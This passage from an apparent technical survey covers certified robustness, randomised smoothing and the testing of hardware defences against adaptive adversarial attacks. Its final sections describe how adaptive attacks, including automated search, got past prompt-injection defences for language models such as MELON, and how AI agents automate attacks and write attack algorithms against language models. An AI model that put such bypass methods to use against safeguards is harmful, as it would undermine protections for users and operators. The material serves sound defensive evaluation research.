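Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. $R$ is the certified radius. A classifier with such a guarantee has certified robustness.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $f$ gives the right label to 90% of noisy copies and one wrong label to the other 10%. Then $R$ is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes each by 8/255 moves the picture by $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than five times $R$. If every colour value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers only about 1.5/255 per value.

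An attack larger than the certified radius may fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they fooled it on 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the radius and on 53% within twice the radius.

### Why the proof holds

Suppose there are only two labels. The attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, so the noisy copies are centred on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. We know only that $f$ is right on 90% of the copies around $x$. We then find the classifier that meets this condition and is right least often around $x+\delta$.

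That classifier makes its mistakes where the move makes copies most likely to land, which is far out in the direction of δ. It therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and is wrong everywhere beyond it. After the move, it is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 0.2 lowers this probability from 90% to 68%, a move of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, and a move of 0.4 lowers it to 38%. The majority changes at 50%, so the radius is 0.32. No real network with the same $p_A$ can do worse, so the theorem needs no assumptions about $f$. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

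EOT defeated earlier random defences by attacking their average behaviour. Randomised smoothing's guarantee covers that average, so there is no adversarial example of $g$ inside the radius, however many runs an attacker averages over. The guarantee requires the attacker to choose the perturbation before the defender draws the noise. If a product reused one published set of noise patterns, an attacker could target those patterns, and the theorem wouldn't cover the attack.

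### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and assume that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up.
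4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

On one graphics processor, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures takes over 1,500 processor-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the vote's outcome.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. Certifying the full 1.74 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label.

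A prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied and the classifier often abstains.

Retrying helps an attacker less here than against other random defences. Inside the radius, each prediction has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong label, so an attacker who tries a thousand times has at most a 63% chance of succeeding. The defender can reduce this chance by setting a limit stricter than 0.1%.

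### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Apart from the small sampling risk, it is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack of that size. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is only an upper bound.

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues with the best σ for each radius:

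| Euclidean radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 0.5 is small for such large pictures, because changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture by one brightness level moves it by 1.5. More noise increases the radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls.

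Much of the later progress came from removing the noise before classification. The theorem allows any $f$, so a designer can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as $f$. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, work well as denoisers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed that any error in the model's estimate of the noise stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. They therefore searched for the noise patterns that most confuse the classifier and trained it on them. They report the best certified accuracy to date for Euclidean perturbations on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

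*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports strikingly high certified accuracy using a different measure of attack size, the sum of all absolute changes. At a radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. That radius is still small, because an 8/255 attack has a size of about 96 by this measure. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as locally linear. Cohen's proof needs a true lower bound on $p_A$, and a linear approximation provides one only if its error has a proven limit.

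*LipNeXt* (2026) produces deterministic certificates without noise by limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input, and it extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. It argues that smoothing's risk of false certificates, up to 0.1%, is unacceptable for critical uses. This seems a minor problem, because with 100,000 copies, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Smoothing's small radius and thousands of runs per picture are more serious limitations.

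*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate can even help an attacker. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack that calculates the certified radius and then searches only beyond it. This attack finds adversarial examples more often than earlier ones.

### Noise between the layers

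Noise in a chip arises inside the network, so a proof about noise on the input doesn't apply to it directly. PixelDP, an earlier form of smoothing by Lecuyer and colleagues, allows noise after an inner layer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) bases it on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. PixelDP treats the picture as the group and small changes to its pixels as changes to one person's data.

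Suppose a layer produces a list of numbers $z$, and the network adds Laplace noise of scale $b$ to each one. (Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise.) If an attack changes $z$ by a total of $s$, no outcome becomes more or less likely by a factor of more than $e^{s/b}$. A label with 90% of the vote therefore keeps at least $0.9\,e^{-s/b}$, while a rival with 10% gets at most $0.1\,e^{s/b}$. The first label stays ahead as long as

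$$e^{2s/b} < 9, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < 1.1\,b$$

However, the attacker changes the pixels, and the layers before the noise can enlarge that change by the time it reaches $z$. The designer has to know the sensitivity of these layers, which is the largest factor by which they can enlarge a change. If that factor is ten, the guarantee covers pixel changes of only $0.11\,b$. The factor can be very large in an ordinary network, so PixelDP limits it during training or puts the noise close to the input.

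The noise must be added at a point that all information about the picture passes through. ResNets, the type of network IBM ran on its chip, have many connections that skip layers, so the noise would have to be added where the paths have rejoined.

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory of noise inside a network to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. A designer still has to know which distribution the noise follows.

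### What a chip's noise would have to satisfy

For a chip's own noise to earn a certificate like these, it would need:

- a known distribution, since the radius depends on the noise's strength and shape
- a known place in the network, with no path around it
- a proven limit on the sensitivity of everything before that place
- independent draws, both between runs and between the numbers in one run
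- enough repetitions to estimate the vote.

Analog chips have trouble with the first of these. *Noisy Machines* (2020) models analog errors as Gaussian but notes that they vary with manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature. If the designer assumes a σ of 0.25 and the real value is 0.20, a certificate of 0.32 should have been 0.26. The assumed shape of the noise can also be wrong. In *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026), which uses 75,000 measurements from 3,000 memory devices, the spread of the noise changed with the stored conductance, so the model uses tables of measured values instead of a single formula.

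Noise that depends on the input causes a deeper problem, because the proofs compare the same noise around two different centres, and the attacker's change to the input also alters the noise. Lammie and colleagues classify programming noise as input-dependent. It also fails the independence condition, because every run on the same chip contains the same programming errors.

They classify the constantly changing read noise as independent of the input, which makes it the better candidate. It would still need to be independent across outputs. If a voltage fluctuation raises all the outputs by the same amount, the differences between them contain no noise, and an attacker can change those differences freely.

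Repetition would offset some of the energy savings of analog chips, since a vote of 100 copies takes 100 runs. But smoothing on a digital chip takes just as many runs, so the analog chip could still use less energy.

A simpler option is to add Gaussian noise to the picture with a reliable random number generator and treat the whole analog chip as $f$. Cohen's theorem allows $f$ to be random, so the chip's own noise can have any distribution, provided the chip behaves the same way during certification and use. The guarantee then comes entirely from the added noise. The analog noise will probably weaken the guarantee by lowering $p_A$, and if the conductances drift, the owner has to certify the chip again.

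### Guarantees from quantum noise

Quantum computing has produced the most direct attempts to get a guarantee from physical noise. A quantum classifier encodes an input in the state of one or more qubits, applies a trained circuit and measures the result. The outcome is random, so the classifier repeats the run and chooses the most frequent label.

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, studied depolarising noise, which completely scrambles the state with probability $p$. With $K$ labels, it changes the probability of label $k$ from $y_k$ to

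$$\tilde y_k = \frac{p}{K} + (1-p)\,y_k$$

They used a quantum version of differential privacy to derive a certified distance. For two labels, it is

$$\tau = \frac{p}{2(1-p)}\left(\sqrt{\tilde y_A/\tilde y_B}-1\right)$$

where τ is the trace distance, which runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that a measurement can always tell apart. For an input with probabilities of 90% and 10% before the noise, the formula gives:

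| Noise strength $p$ | Probabilities after noise | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% and 14% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 70% and 30% | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 54% and 46% | 0.38 |

The certified distance grows with $p$, but the noise doesn't make a classifier more robust if the classifier knows the label probabilities exactly. Du and colleagues also prove that depolarising noise never changes which label is most likely, so such a classifier gives the same label with noise as without it on every input, including adversarial ones.

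*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a second guarantee, which needs no noise. It equals half the gap between the two probabilities, or 0.40 in this example. Du's formula approaches 0.40 as $p$ approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The numbers grow because the formula underestimates the classifier's existing robustness less as noise increases.

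The noise makes the leading label harder to identify. The number of measurements needed grows with $1/(1-p)^2$, so $p = 0.9$ requires a hundred times as many as $p = 0$. In a simulation by Du and colleagues with $p = 0.5$, the exact probabilities gave the right label for an attacked input, but the classifier mislabelled it with 50 measurements and labelled it correctly with 500.

The proof also assumes that depolarising noise is the only kind present. Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, simulated this noise on more datasets and found that it did not improve robustness with more than two classes. For two-class problems, it helped mainly at large perturbations, when accuracy was already near or below 50%. On two classes from CIFAR-10, noise of strength 0.5 reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 82.5% to 49%. Under Du's model, the predicted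 labels shouldn't have changed, so the simulated noise presumably did not meet the proof's requirement that noise scramble the whole state evenly.

In *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) measured certified distances on a real device with one qubit, using 100 handwritten zeros and ones. The results followed the predicted trend but deviated from the theory because the device also had bit-flip and phase-flip errors. Five of the 88 certified pictures were misclassified, which is possible because a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable.

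Other proposals use other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound from random rotations and tests it in simulations with noise from IBM's 7-qubit device. *QShield* (2026) reviews several such guarantees and notes that each depends on explicit assumptions about the noise or the attacker.

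### Attacks on the random number generator

Even smoothing in software relies on a source of random numbers. Dahiya and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls this source can falsify certificates without changing the model or the image.

They modified PCG64, the default generator in the widely used NumPy library. It produces 64 random bits at a time. To turn them into a normally distributed number, NumPy uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the rest for the position within the slice. One of their attacks changes only the sign bit, turning some or all of the negative numbers positive.

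If all the numbers are positive, the noise has only about 60% of the spread that the radius formula assumes. The noise also only brightens the picture, so the samples never test what happens when an attacker darkens it. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, this attack more than doubled the certified radius for 18% of the pictures that kept their label, and overstated one radius by a factor of 81.

Milder versions are harder to notice. One, which moves some of the random numbers closer to zero, at least doubled the radius for 4% of pictures. It passed a standard test for normality with 5,000 samples. The official US tests for random number generators detected it only in sequences of more than 100,000 bits, far above the recommended minimum of 100 bits for the relevant tests.

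These tests come from cryptography, where the main requirement is that nobody can predict the next number. Smoothing also needs the numbers to follow the right distribution, so an unpredictable generator can still lead to false certificates.

Such tampering has happened before. The US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in a standard random number generator, which the security company RSA then made the default in its encryption library. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the final noise distribution and treating the code that shapes it as part of the system the defender must protect.

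Physical generators have the same problem. Dahiya and colleagues point out that the distribution of a physical generator's output is hard to determine, because it can depend on surroundings that the designer doesn't control. An analog chip that supplies the noise for a certificate would be such a generator. An attacker who could cool the chip or adjust its supply voltage might change σ, and the owner would go on reporting the radius calculated from the old value.

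## How to test a hardware defence against an adaptive attacker

Most hardware defences have no certificate of robustness like the one randomised smoothing provides. The evidence for them consists of attacks that failed, so it is only as good as those attacks. Most of the rules researchers have worked out for testing software defences also apply to hardware. But a hardware defence needs separate tests for an attacker who has a simulator, a similar chip or the chip itself.

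### Rules for any defence

A test starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini and colleagues require one because the designer could otherwise reply that any successful attack broke some unstated condition, so nobody could refute the claim. Attackers also have to stay within the threat model. If a designer claims robustness only to changes of up to 8/255, a successful attack at 16/255 doesn't refute the claim.

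The attacker should know how the defence works, within the limits of the threat model. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum".

By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested against some adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, staying close to plain gradient descent and using a loss that accurately measured the attack's success.

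One of the thirteen was a detector that adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its inventors tested it using EOT with PGD's usual loss and reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial pictures. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these, and none once the attackers applied EOT to the new objective. Testing a device that compares a low-voltage run with a normal one requires the same kind of attack, because PGD's usual loss does not include the comparison.

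Other people also need to be able to repeat the test. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that attacked the 2018 conference defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. Researchers can't download a chip, so its designer should publish a simulator and recordings of the real device's inputs and outputs, and offer remote access if possible.

Despite these rules, defences continue to fail soon after publication. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a persistent cycle and concludes that no current defence for systems that handle both images and text satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

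### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Bunzel describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness. It ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but its entry rules restrict random and non-differentiable models. Many chips that add noise or round values heavily would therefore not qualify, so their designers have to build their own tests.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of AutoAttack, the standard one and one for random models. The standard version combines two forms of PGD with Square Attack and an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The random version keeps only PGD, with two different losses, and uses EOT to average each gradient over several runs.

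Both versions use a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found so far.

Fresh noise can make a good step look like a failure, so this procedure may shrink its steps too soon. The picture it keeps as the best may only have had a lucky noise draw. The random version is a reasonable first attack on a noisy chip, but it includes no attack that works without gradients, so the tester has to add a query attack. The tester also has to try using more runs to estimate each gradient.

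### A ladder of attackers

The next table lists five attackers in order of increasing access to the hardware.

| Attacker | What they can use | Attacks to run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hardware | The network's weights, with exact arithmetic | PGD on the digital version, then send the finished pictures to the chip |
| Has a simulator | A model of this type of chip and its typical errors | PGD through the simulator, averaged over many simulated chips |
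| Owns another chip | A chip of the same type, with its own individual errors | PGD with that chip in the loop |
| Queries the target | The target's scores or labels for any picture | Square Attack, a label-only attack, and PGD through a copy fitted to the replies |
| Measures inside the target | The inputs and outputs of each hidden part | PGD through the measured values, averaged over runs |

An attacker with more access can still use all the weaker attacks, so robust accuracy should never rise as access increases. In practice it sometimes does, as on the simulated crossbars, where an attacker with the wrong chip model could do worse than one with no chip model.

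To avoid this, the tester can score each picture under the attack that works best on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Let $\mathcal{A}_k$ be the set of attacks available to attacker $k$, including those of every attacker with less access. Let $s_i(a)$ be the probability that the chip still labels picture $i$ correctly after attack $a$. Robust accuracy over $n$ pictures is then

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_k} s_i(a)$$

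The formula can give a much lower accuracy than an ordinary table of attacks. If two attacks each fool the network on 30% of pictures, with no overlap, the table lists 70% accuracy for both, while the formula gives 40%.

If the chip is noisy, the tester should also choose the best attack for each picture using one set of runs, then measure its success on fresh runs. Otherwise, random errors can look like successful attacks. For example, if the chip mislabels even harmless pictures 5% of the time and the tester tries ten useless attacks once each, at least one will seem to succeed on 40% of pictures.

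### Checks that the attack works

Carlini and colleagues provide a long checklist but warn against following it blindly. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences fail a few. The checks are most useful to a tester who knows what fault each can reveal.

Testers can detect gradient masking by comparing white-box, query and transfer attacks on each image, since the white-box attack should almost never do worse than the others. On a noisy chip, a white-box attack outperforming the query attacks is a less reliable sign that gradients aren't masked, because noise also misleads most query attacks. The tester should therefore repeat each query and average the outputs.

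Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. They work best when the source model closely resembles the target and the attacker finds inputs that the source model misclassifies with high confidence.

Testers can detect a failed attack search by raising the perturbation budget and checking whether accuracy falls to zero. At a budget of 0.5, half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. One of the thirteen defences, a set of networks whose combined answers form an error-correcting code, still kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its inventors took the fall to 40% as evidence against gradient masking, but a working search would have pushed accuracy much lower.

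Tramèr and colleagues took the same figure as a sign of a fault, and found that the code computed logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed those steps and added restarts, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Raising the number of steps shows whether the attack stopped too early. Another of the thirteen defences trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its inventors used ten steps of PGD. The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack:

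| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as the inventors ran it | 48% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

A different attack starts from a badly distorted picture that the network already misclassifies and moves back towards the original along the decision boundary. Searching from this direction found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, even though PGD's results had levelled off by 250 steps.

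An attack that takes many steps can also fail if tiny changes to the input make the network's output jump. The defence k-Winners-Take-All causes such jumps by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Even with 400 steps instead of the original 40, PGD found adversarial examples against it only by chance.

Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the picture at each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Hardware that rounds heavily can produce the same kind of jumps, so a tester should try averaging over nearby inputs even when the chip is deterministic.

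Carlini and colleagues advise first attacking a random defence with its randomness fixed to a single draw. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is faulty, and more runs won't help. Once it works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and raise the number of runs per gradient until the model's accuracy stops falling. The tester can't switch off the noise in an analog chip, but can omit it in a simulator or remove most of it by averaging repeated runs of each layer.

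### Checks on the hidden part

The attacks so far may fail because the tester lacks a usable gradient through the hidden component. Training a differentiable copy of it, as an attacker could do with LightOn's optical layer, addresses this:

1. Fit the copy to recorded inputs and outputs, keeping some back to check it.
2. Make small changes to new inputs and check that the copy predicts how the real outputs change, since the attack depends on slopes.
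3. Run PGD through the copy and try the finished pictures on the real device.
4. Add the device's replies to the data, refit the copy and repeat until the attack stops improving.

If PGD can't fool the copy, the attack needs to be improved. If it fools the copy but not the device, the copy may be wrong in the region the attack explores, which is why the last step matters.

An evaluator who is given the hidden values can measure how much of the protection depends on secrecy. This is easy in a simulation, where the designer already has the values. For a physical medium that nobody has measured, the evaluator has to use a well-fitted copy instead.

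The tester should also add noise in software to the digital network, adjust it until clean accuracy equals the chip's, and run the same attacks. This shows whether the hardware does anything that a random number generator couldn't. Let $R_{\text{hidden}}$ and $R_{\text{known}}$ be the chip's robust accuracy before and after the attacker learns the hidden values, $R_{\text{noise}}$ that of the software version with noise, and $R_{\text{digital}}$ that of the plain digital network. The reported gain then splits into

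$$R_{\text{hidden}} - R_{\text{digital}} = (R_{\text{hidden}} - R_{\text{known}}) + (R_{\text{known}} - R_{\text{noise}}) + (R_{\text{noise}} - R_{\text{digital}})$$

The three terms are the protection lost when the attacker learns the secret, the protection that comes from this particular hardware, and the protection that any noise with the same effect on accuracy would provide.

Repeated tries show whether an attacker can beat a defence by resubmitting the same input until it is misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that mislabelled the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker only had to keep submitting the picture. Designers should report accuracy after one, ten and a hundred tries, unless the threat model limits the attacker to one.

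Finally, the tester should report how many queries, how much time and how much money the attack took. Carlini and colleagues say that query attacks often need over 100,000 queries per picture. At a millisecond per query, running 100,000 queries on each of 1,000 pictures would take a chip about 28 hours. A slow emulator may allow only a few hundred queries, in which case high accuracy under attack is probably due more to the emulator's speed than to the defence.

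### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. An analog chip runs an image classifier that is 92% accurate in software and 88% accurate on the chip. PGD leaves the software version with 20% accuracy. The designer tries the same altered pictures on the chip, gets 60%, and announces a gain of 40 points. An evaluator then works through the ladder with 1,000 pictures:

| Attacker | Accuracy on the chip | Gain over software | Cost of the attack |
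|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hardware | 60% | 40 points | 1 hour on a graphics processor |
| Has a simulator | 48% | 28 points | 2 days of programming |
| Owns another chip | 42% | 22 points | $300 and 1 day |
| Queries the target | 33% | 13 points | 10,000 queries per picture |
| Measures inside the target | 26% | 6 points | $20,000 of equipment and 3 weeks |

The simulator removes 12 points because many of the original adversarial pictures had only just crossed the decision boundary, and the chip's errors moved them back. With the simulator, the attacker can push the pictures further past the boundary. A second chip lets the attacker correct mistakes in the simulator, while queries and internal measurements reveal the errors specific to the target chip.

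The evaluator then raises the number of steps from 50 to 400 and the runs per gradient from 5 to 40. Accuracy under the strongest attack drops from 26% to 23%, and doubling both again leaves it at 23%. The same increase would probably lower the accuracy in the other rows too.

Software noise that reduces clean accuracy to 88% leaves 22% accuracy under the same attack. Of the 40 points, 37 depend on what the attacker doesn't know, 1 comes from the hardware and 2 would come from any similar noise. With 1,000 pictures, a result of 23% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the hardware's 1 point could be due to chance.

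Trying each attacked picture several times removes the chip's remaining advantage. Suppose the chip always mislabels 72% of the attacked pictures, mislabels another 10% half the time, and never mislabels the other 18%. If one mislabelling is enough for the attacker, the chip's accuracy is 18 + 5 = 23% with one try but 18.3% with five. The software network gives the same answer every time, so its accuracy stays at 20%, slightly above the chip's.

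A real chip might do better. If accuracy stayed near 55% after the internal measurements and the software noise still gave 22%, the hardware would be contributing over 30 points that didn't depend on secrecy, and the evaluator would have good reason to look for the mechanism.

### A random model from 2026

Habibi and colleagues ran several of these checks on a software model whose randomness comes from within the network. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, each of which pulls its neighbours towards a common rhythm, and they start from random positions on every run. The network never sees adversarial examples in training. These are its results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

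| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models, 20 runs per gradient | 76.63% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Some of the checks look good. Accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps, and the last doubling, from 50 to 100, lowers it by only 0.4 points. Square Attack is less effective than the white-box attacks, as expected.

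The transfer attack is the exception. Its examples, made on an ordinary network of a different design, do more damage than white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. The white-box attacks must therefore be missing many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it.

Counting a picture as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it would lower the result further. AutoAttack fools the model on about 10% of all pictures and the transfer attack on about 16%. Accuracy against both would be between 60% and 71%, depending on how many pictures both attacks succeed on. The claimed 76.63% is therefore already too high, although 60% would still be impressive for a network without adversarial training.

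In another experiment, a version with the randomness switched off and slightly different training settings kept 76.81%, so random starting positions explain little of the robustness. Because that version is deterministic, testers can attack it with the full standard AutoAttack and by averaging over nearby inputs.

Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues think the extra freedom lets adversarial changes bypass the coupling, but gradient masking in the two-dimensional version would explain the same numbers. Attacking the two-dimensional network with adversarial examples made on the four-dimensional one would be a good way to distinguish these explanations, since the networks are similar and the four-dimensional one's gradients clearly work. The paper also reports no test with larger perturbation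 budgets or with different numbers of runs per gradient in AutoAttack.

### Which access is realistic

Designers can object, as IBM's researchers did for their chip, that the last attacker on the ladder hardly exists. This is a fair point about risk, since a company that keeps its chips in a guarded data centre has little reason to fear an attacker with a probe.

A robustness claim has to include the access the attacker is assumed to have. For example, "robust to attackers who can query the chip but not open it" can be tested, and an attack that involves opening the chip to probe it wouldn't refute the claim. A claim of robustness to white-box attacks is false if the attacker never had the hardware. The assumed access also has to fit the product. The owner of a phone or a car can query its chip indefinitely, and anyone can buy a second one.

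Limiting the attacker's computing power is harder to justify than limiting access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They attacked twelve defences for language models, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

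Two of the twelve defences relied on something the attacker supposedly didn't know, as defences with hidden hardware components do. One, MELON, guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. MELON runs the model a second time with a secret request to summarise the material. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the document, not the user.

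An automated search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find texts that triggered the action only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, the rate rose to 95%, so keeping the design secret reduced the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

Nasr and colleagues also found that automated attacks weren't enough to test a defence. On a selected subset of tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. They advise designers to try to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

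### AI agents and the price of an attack

Adaptive attacks have taken a lot of work, mainly because an expert has to study each defence and write code to attack it. AI agents now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course for students. For each defence, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return adversarial examples within a fixed budget. It succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

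Their agent works in four stages. It gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step and extends this to a full iterative attack. With the best model in the first version of the study, it got 31 of the 51 research defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed a single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. Some randomised defences stopped it at the first stage because their outputs varied between runs and the agent failed to detect that its code was already correct.

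The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the best combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably break more.

Agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models that beat more than 30 existing ones. They did this mostly by recombining and tuning known methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Agents can now automate adaptive attacks on many defences, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks can't be automated. Agents still fail on other defences that a human expert might break.

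An AI agent can speed up the programming for an attack on a hardware defence, but it doesn't give the attacker access to the hardware. It can write a simulator from a published description, fit a copy to recorded outputs or run thousands of variations of PGD, but someone still has to supply the chip or its measurements. In the invented example, the attack would still take three weeks of laboratory work, though the two days of programming might shrink to an hour. Designers have the same tools and better access to their own hardware, so they can run these attacks before they publish.
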